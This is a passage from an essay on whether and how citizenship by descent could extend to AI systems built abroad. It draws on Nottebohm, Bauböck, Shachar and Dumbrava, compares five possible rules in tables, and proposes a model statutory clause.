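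| Citizen abroad, without enough days, uses servers at home | Passes by birthplace | Passes by birthplace |
| Citizen born abroad, without enough days, finishes on a ship of their own country on the high seas | Fails | Passes by birthplace |
| The same citizen finishes in orbit | Fails | Fails |
| Citizen AI system, built at home, builds another abroad alone | Fails until the parent is at least 16 | Passes |
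| Citizen AI system, built abroad, builds another abroad alone | Fails until the parent is at least 16 and has enough days | Fails until the parent has 1,095 days |
| Citizen AI system, built abroad, copies itself abroad | Depends on whether the copy is the same person, a sibling or a child | Same |

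## Writing a descent rule for AI systems

Under the present American test, an AI system that Martin built to answer letters for a Berlin savings bank would be a citizen, while one that Anita designed for hospitals in Ohio would not. A legislature that has decided to admit some AI systems to citizenship but dislikes this result might want to write its own rule for systems built abroad. It would have to work from the purpose of the existing limits and from theories scholars developed for humans, so applying those theories to AI systems always requires inference.

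### What a developer's years predict

Legislators count a parent's years in the country because they cannot measure a newborn's ties to it. A mother who lived in Ohio until she was 20 will probably speak English to her daughter in Lyon, take her to visit her grandparents, and have somewhere to go if the family moves back. This guess is wrong for many families, but it is reasonable because most parents and children live together for years.

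A developer influences a system differently from the way a parent influences a child. A language model learns most of what it knows from text written by people all over the world. The company that runs it usually decides which customers it serves and where its servers are. Martin's 15 years in the United States did not bring his system any American users.

A developer's background might matter more for a small system. If Martin wrote all the training examples himself, the system might pick up his opinions and turns of phrase. He might also move back to Ohio and take the weights with him. But on a team of 300, one engineer's background would have little effect.

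Before copying the human residence rule, a legislature could test whether a developer's time in the country predicts where a system's users will be. It could take a few hundred systems its citizens had built abroad, record how many days each developer had spent in the country beforehand, and check where the users were a year later. If the days predicted the users' location no better than the first customer's address did, there would be little reason to count them. Nobody appears to have done such a study.

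The legislature would also have less need to predict what ties an AI system will form. A baby needs a nationality long before it has ties of its own, but an AI system can start work soon after its training ends, and its operator's records could show within months whom it serves.

### The genuine connection in *Nottebohm*

The best-known legal standard for a person's own ties comes from the *Nottebohm* case. Friedrich Nottebohm, a German businessman based in Guatemala since 1905, became a citizen of Liechtenstein in October 1939, a few weeks after war began in Europe. He had never lived in Liechtenstein, and he then went back to Guatemala. Guatemala later treated him as an enemy and seized his property, and Liechtenstein sued on his behalf.

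In 1955 the International Court of Justice held that Guatemala did not have to accept the claim, because Nottebohm had too little connection to Liechtenstein. The court described nationality as a legal bond based on "a social fact of attachment, a genuine connection of existence, interests, and sentiments" (quoted in Rainer Bauböck, *Stakeholder Citizenship*, 2008).

Critics object to treating this as a general test. The court decided only whether Guatemala had to accept Liechtenstein's claim, and Liechtenstein remained free to treat Nottebohm as its citizen. The ruling left him with no country that could sue on his behalf, since he had lost his German nationality. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, declined to require a genuine link before a state could protect its citizens abroad. It warned that strictly requiring one would deny this protection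 to millions of people who have moved away from their country of citizenship or inherited the citizenship of a country they hardly know.

For an AI system, "existence" could mean the place where it runs, although its operator can change that overnight. "Interests" applies only if the system has interests apart from those of the company that uses it. "Sentiments" would be the least useful part of the test, because a developer could train a system to express love for any country.

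*Nottebohm* would matter more after a system became a citizen. If Canada gave citizenship to a system that had run only in Zurich, and a Swiss company damaged it, Switzerland might cite the case and refuse to hear Canada's complaint.

### A stake in the country's future

Bauböck sees the judgment as an early statement of his own principle that citizenship should go to everyone with a stake in a country's future, and only to them. A stake in this sense comes from the facts of a person's life, such as growing up in the country, living there for a long time or having close family there, rather than from choice.

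Bauböck prefers this to two rival principles. One would give citizenship to everyone subject to a country's laws. He objects that it includes too many people inside the territory, perhaps even temporary visitors, and wrongly excludes emigrants. The other would include everyone whose interests the country's decisions affect, so its trade policy or industrial emissions could give people on the other side of the world a claim. Both would work badly for AI systems. A system could become subject to a new country's laws whenever its operator switched servers, and an American decision to restrict exports of AI chips could affect systems almost everywhere.

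Bauböck argues that citizenship should not pass automatically beyond the first generation born abroad. When he wrote, seven of the 15 older members of the European Union and all 12 newer ones let emigrants pass citizenship on indefinitely without living in the country. He thought many people who used these rules mainly wanted an EU passport. In later work he made an exception for families where a parent had returned to live in the country, which is close to Canada's present test.

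A generational limit makes sense for humans because a family's ties to a country usually weaken over generations. An emigrant's grandson may not speak the language or know anyone there. This doesn't happen when an AI system is copied. The tenth copy has the same weights as the first, so it contains the same information about Canada.

A system might have a stake in a country if its future depended on that country. Suppose a province required a system that handles patient records to stay on servers within its borders, and no hospital elsewhere could use it. If the province closed the service, the system could not run anywhere else. A general-purpose chatbot that its operator could move to Norway within a day would have a much weaker claim. Bauböck thinks that democracy as we know it could not work in a society of nomads, because it needs a stable core of people who see their future in the country.

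He also rejects granting citizenship as a reward to the most useful applicants. On this view, a system that had designed a vaccine would have no better claim than one that sorted parking fines.

Bauböck might well reject all these claims. He has opposed citizenship for domesticated animals because he considers political communities that last across generations part of the human condition, and he could oppose it for software on the same grounds.

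### Citizenship by connection

Ayelet Shachar, a legal scholar, would give more weight to the life a person has led in a country. In Rorotoko's *The Birthright Lottery* (2009), an introduction to her book of that name, she proposes *jus nexi*, or citizenship by connection, which draws on property law doctrines that can give people title because they have put down roots. Long-term residents could become citizens if their lives had become bound up with a country's society and economy. Shachar considers how this might apply even to people who entered unlawfully.

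In a reply to critics, Shachar gives the example of Sandra McIntyre, a retired grandmother in Canada. She was born just across the border in New York State to lawful immigrants to Canada, who drove her home when she was a few hours old. She went to school, worked and raised her children in Canada, and voted in every election. In her late fifties she applied for a passport and learned that she was not a citizen.

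An AI system could have a similar history. A developer might finish it on a server in Norway and move it the same day to a hospital laboratory in Winnipeg, where it works for eight years. The length of its stay alone would be weak evidence of a connection, since a centrifuge can stay in a laboratory just as long. McIntyre also had neighbours, children and a record of volunteering, which would be hard to find in the system's case. The best evidence might be that particular patients and staff had come to rely on the system and that another could not easily replace it.

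Shachar intends *jus nexi* to work alongside birthplace and descent and to let more people become citizens. A legislature could not cite her in support of a connection test that denies citizenship to systems that would otherwise inherit it.

Shachar objects to inherited citizenship because it resembles the entailed estates of medieval England, which stayed in one family for generations. She would still let people inherit citizenship but would place a levy on those who inherit it in rich countries, to help give people born elsewhere at least a basic standard of living. A similar levy on every AI system that inherited citizenship would give a company a reason not to create a million citizens, though Shachar proposed hers for fairness and not to control numbers.

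### Whether to abandon descent

The political scientist Costica Dumbrava would go further and end citizenship by descent altogether. In the opening essay of a debate published in *Debating Transformations of National Citizenship* (Bauböck 2018), he argued that descent has historically served ethnic nationalism, that it fits poorly with modern ways of having children, and that states could protect children by other means.

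Dumbrava's second argument is the most relevant to AI. In one case, a Japanese couple hired a surrogate mother in India, used an egg from an anonymous donor, and divorced a month before the birth. The baby, Manji, had a genetic mother, a surrogate mother and an intended mother, but no obvious legal mother. Japan refused her a passport, and she travelled there on a certificate listing her as stateless. In an American case, a man who had given sperm to a friend became the legal father because they had used a turkey baster, which the court did not consider medical technology. Dumbrava argues that a technicality like this can decide who a child's parents are, and therefore the child's citizenship.

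AI systems would produce many more such cases. Dumbrava imagined a future in which someone could create a child from cells left on a celebrity's coffee cup. Developers who publish a model's weights already allow something comparable, because strangers can download the weights and train new versions. If each version counted as the original developer's child, a Canadian engineer could have thousands of citizen children in countries she had never visited, without knowing they existed.

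Bauböck agreed that biology was a poor guide but wanted to keep citizenship by descent. He proposed that citizenship follow legal parenthood, which could include the people who care for a child. He argued that young children go where their parents go, so they need their parents' citizenship to avoid being stranded. He also argued that citizenship at birth spares democracies from arguing about who belongs.

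This reply would make it easier for a developer to count as a parent, since it requires no blood relationship. But his reasons for keeping descent fit AI systems poorly. Anita could move from London to Chicago and keep using her system over the internet. The company that stores a system's weights is often the closest thing it has to a carer, but that company could not be its legal parent. Automatic citizenship would not avoid a political argument either, if one laboratory could add more citizens in a week than are born in the country in that time.

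Iseult Honohan, another contributor to the debate, suggested that children should inherit citizenship provisionally and keep it as adults only if they had formed a connection, for example by living in the country. A legislature could adapt this by making a system a citizen when it was built and reviewing its ties a year later, but a system that failed the review could become stateless.

Dumbrava suggested that states might wait to grant full citizenship until people had shown the attitudes and skills of citizens, perhaps giving them provisional citizenship in the meantime. Such a test would exclude few AI systems. Many could pass a language and civics exam on the day of their release, and developers could train them to give whatever answers about democracy the examiners wanted.

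Dumbrava accepted in his final reply that ending an institution as widespread as citizenship by descent would "pose serious practical challenges" (quoted in MACIMIDE's *Costica Dumbrava led international debate on the future of ius sanguinis*). Those challenges are much smaller for AI systems, since none of them has citizenship by descent and no family has planned around their having it. A legislature could keep citizenship by descent for humans and decline to extend it to AI systems.

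### Five possible rules

Applying the present human limits to AI systems would be simplest, because officials know how to use them and courts have already interpreted them. Companies would respond by naming as the parent an employee whose childhood residence meets the requirement, or by finishing the training on servers in the home country. Anita's and Léa's systems would still not qualify for citizenship, and would be stateless unless another country gave them a nationality.

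A legislature could instead require the system itself to have been present or at work in the country. This would measure the connection directly, but some versions would be easy to satisfy. If officials counted days on a local server, an operator could meet a Canadian requirement by sending one request a day to a server in Montreal. Counting the people the system served would require real customers, though a company with many identical copies could choose which copies served customers in that country. A system with no other nationality would be stateless until it completed the required period, and one that served 60 countries equally might never complete it.

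Another rule would let citizenship pass from a human to an AI system but never from one AI system to another. A citizen system could not then start a line of citizen descendants on its own. But to get around the rule, an engineer could list herself as the maker of every copy, or the company could call each successor an update of the same system. If a system built another one abroad by itself, the new system would inherit no citizenship and might be stateless.

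A legislature could replace descent with registration by extending Alexander and colleagues' proposed existence certificate to cover citizenship. Their proposal relies on a UN definition of legal identity, which lets an official identification authority establish a person's identity if nobody registered the birth.

Under a registration rule, officials would no longer have to identify a parent, and countries that shared their records could spot a system that had registered twice. Developers would probably look for the country with the easiest requirements, as shipowners do when they choose a flag. The UN-guided process would reduce this problem, but only if most countries followed it. A system with a certificate would still be stateless unless the issuing country also had to grant it citizenship.

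The UN definition would need some changes. It lists sex and place of birth among the basic facts of a person's identity, and it closes the record with a death certificate. An official would have to decide whether to issue one when a company retired a model but kept its weights.

Finally, the legislature could change its mind and deny citizenship to all AI systems, even any it recognised as persons. This would prevent a company from creating voters by copying software, and officials would not have to investigate a system's parents or birthplace. A company could still obtain citizenship for its system in another country and bring it in as a foreigner.

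A recognised system without citizenship would still have some rights. Alexander and colleagues note that in most countries legal identity brings basic protections such as due process and freedom from slavery. A legislature could add a secure right to stay, like the one long-term foreign residents have. Bauböck argues that such a status cannot replace citizenship, because people lose it when they move away and cannot pass it on to children born abroad. Foreign residents can also usually rely on another country's citizenship, but most AI systems would have none. Bauböck recalls that the philosopher Hannah Arendt called citizenship "the right to have rights" after seeing how little human rights had protected stateless refugees.

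The table shows how each rule would work in the United States if every system already had another nationality and the copy counted as a separate person and as the child of Martin's system.

| Rule | Martin's system | Anita's system | A copy that Martin's system makes in Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present American test | Citizen | Not a citizen | Not a citizen |
| System's own work in the country | Not a citizen | Citizen after the required period | Not a citizen |
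| Descent only from a human, with no day count | Citizen | Citizen | Not a citizen |
| Registration | Citizen if it registers | Citizen if it registers | Citizen if it registers |
| No citizenship | Not a citizen | Not a citizen | Not a citizen |

### A model clause

Requiring the system's own work in the country comes closest to what residence conditions are meant to measure, but it needs an exception for statelessness. A short clause could read:

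> (1) An AI system created abroad becomes a citizen on registration if a human citizen is its legal parent and if, for one year, most of the people it served were in [the country].
>
> (2) An AI system created abroad that has a citizen parent, human or not, and no other nationality is a citizen from the day [the country] recognises it as a person.
>
> (3) A parent's place of birth and time in [the country] do not affect a claim under this section.

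The period is one year because developers withdraw most models too soon to meet a three-year requirement like Canada's, however closely the models have worked with people in the country. Some models would have difficulty meeting even a one-year requirement.

Subsection 1 refers to the people a system serves because they are harder to move than a server. Officials would still need a rule for counting them. A hospital's AI system might write notes for 40 doctors about 20,000 patients. If the doctors worked remotely from another country, the result would depend on whether officials counted the doctors or the patients.

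Suppose the United States adopts this clause, and Martin's and Anita's systems both start work on 1 July 2026. Germany has granted nationality to Martin's system, and Britain has granted it to Anita's.

Martin's system does not become an American citizen, because the people it serves are in Berlin. His 15 years in the United States make no difference. Anita's system can register on 1 July 2027, after a year of serving patients in Ohio, even though she has spent only 672 days in the country. If her laboratory withdrew it in March 2027, it would not meet the American requirement but would still be British.

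Now suppose that neither Germany nor Britain recognises AI systems as persons. Subsection 2 makes both systems American citizens as soon as the United States recognises them, even though Martin's system has never served anyone in America. A legislature that found this unacceptable could delete the subsection, but it would then be recognising persons and leaving them stateless.

Subsection 2 would also cover copies. If Martin's system launched 1,000 copies in Berlin, and the law treated each one as a person and as the system's child, all 1,000 could become American citizens. The government could not honestly solve this by refusing to recognise them, because on Alexander and colleagues' account, a natural person exists whether or not a state recognises it. It would have to regulate copying, perhaps by requiring a licence before anyone launched a copy that would count as a new person. American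 officials could enforce that requirement more easily against Martin, who needs them to renew his passport, than against the owner of a data centre in Berlin.
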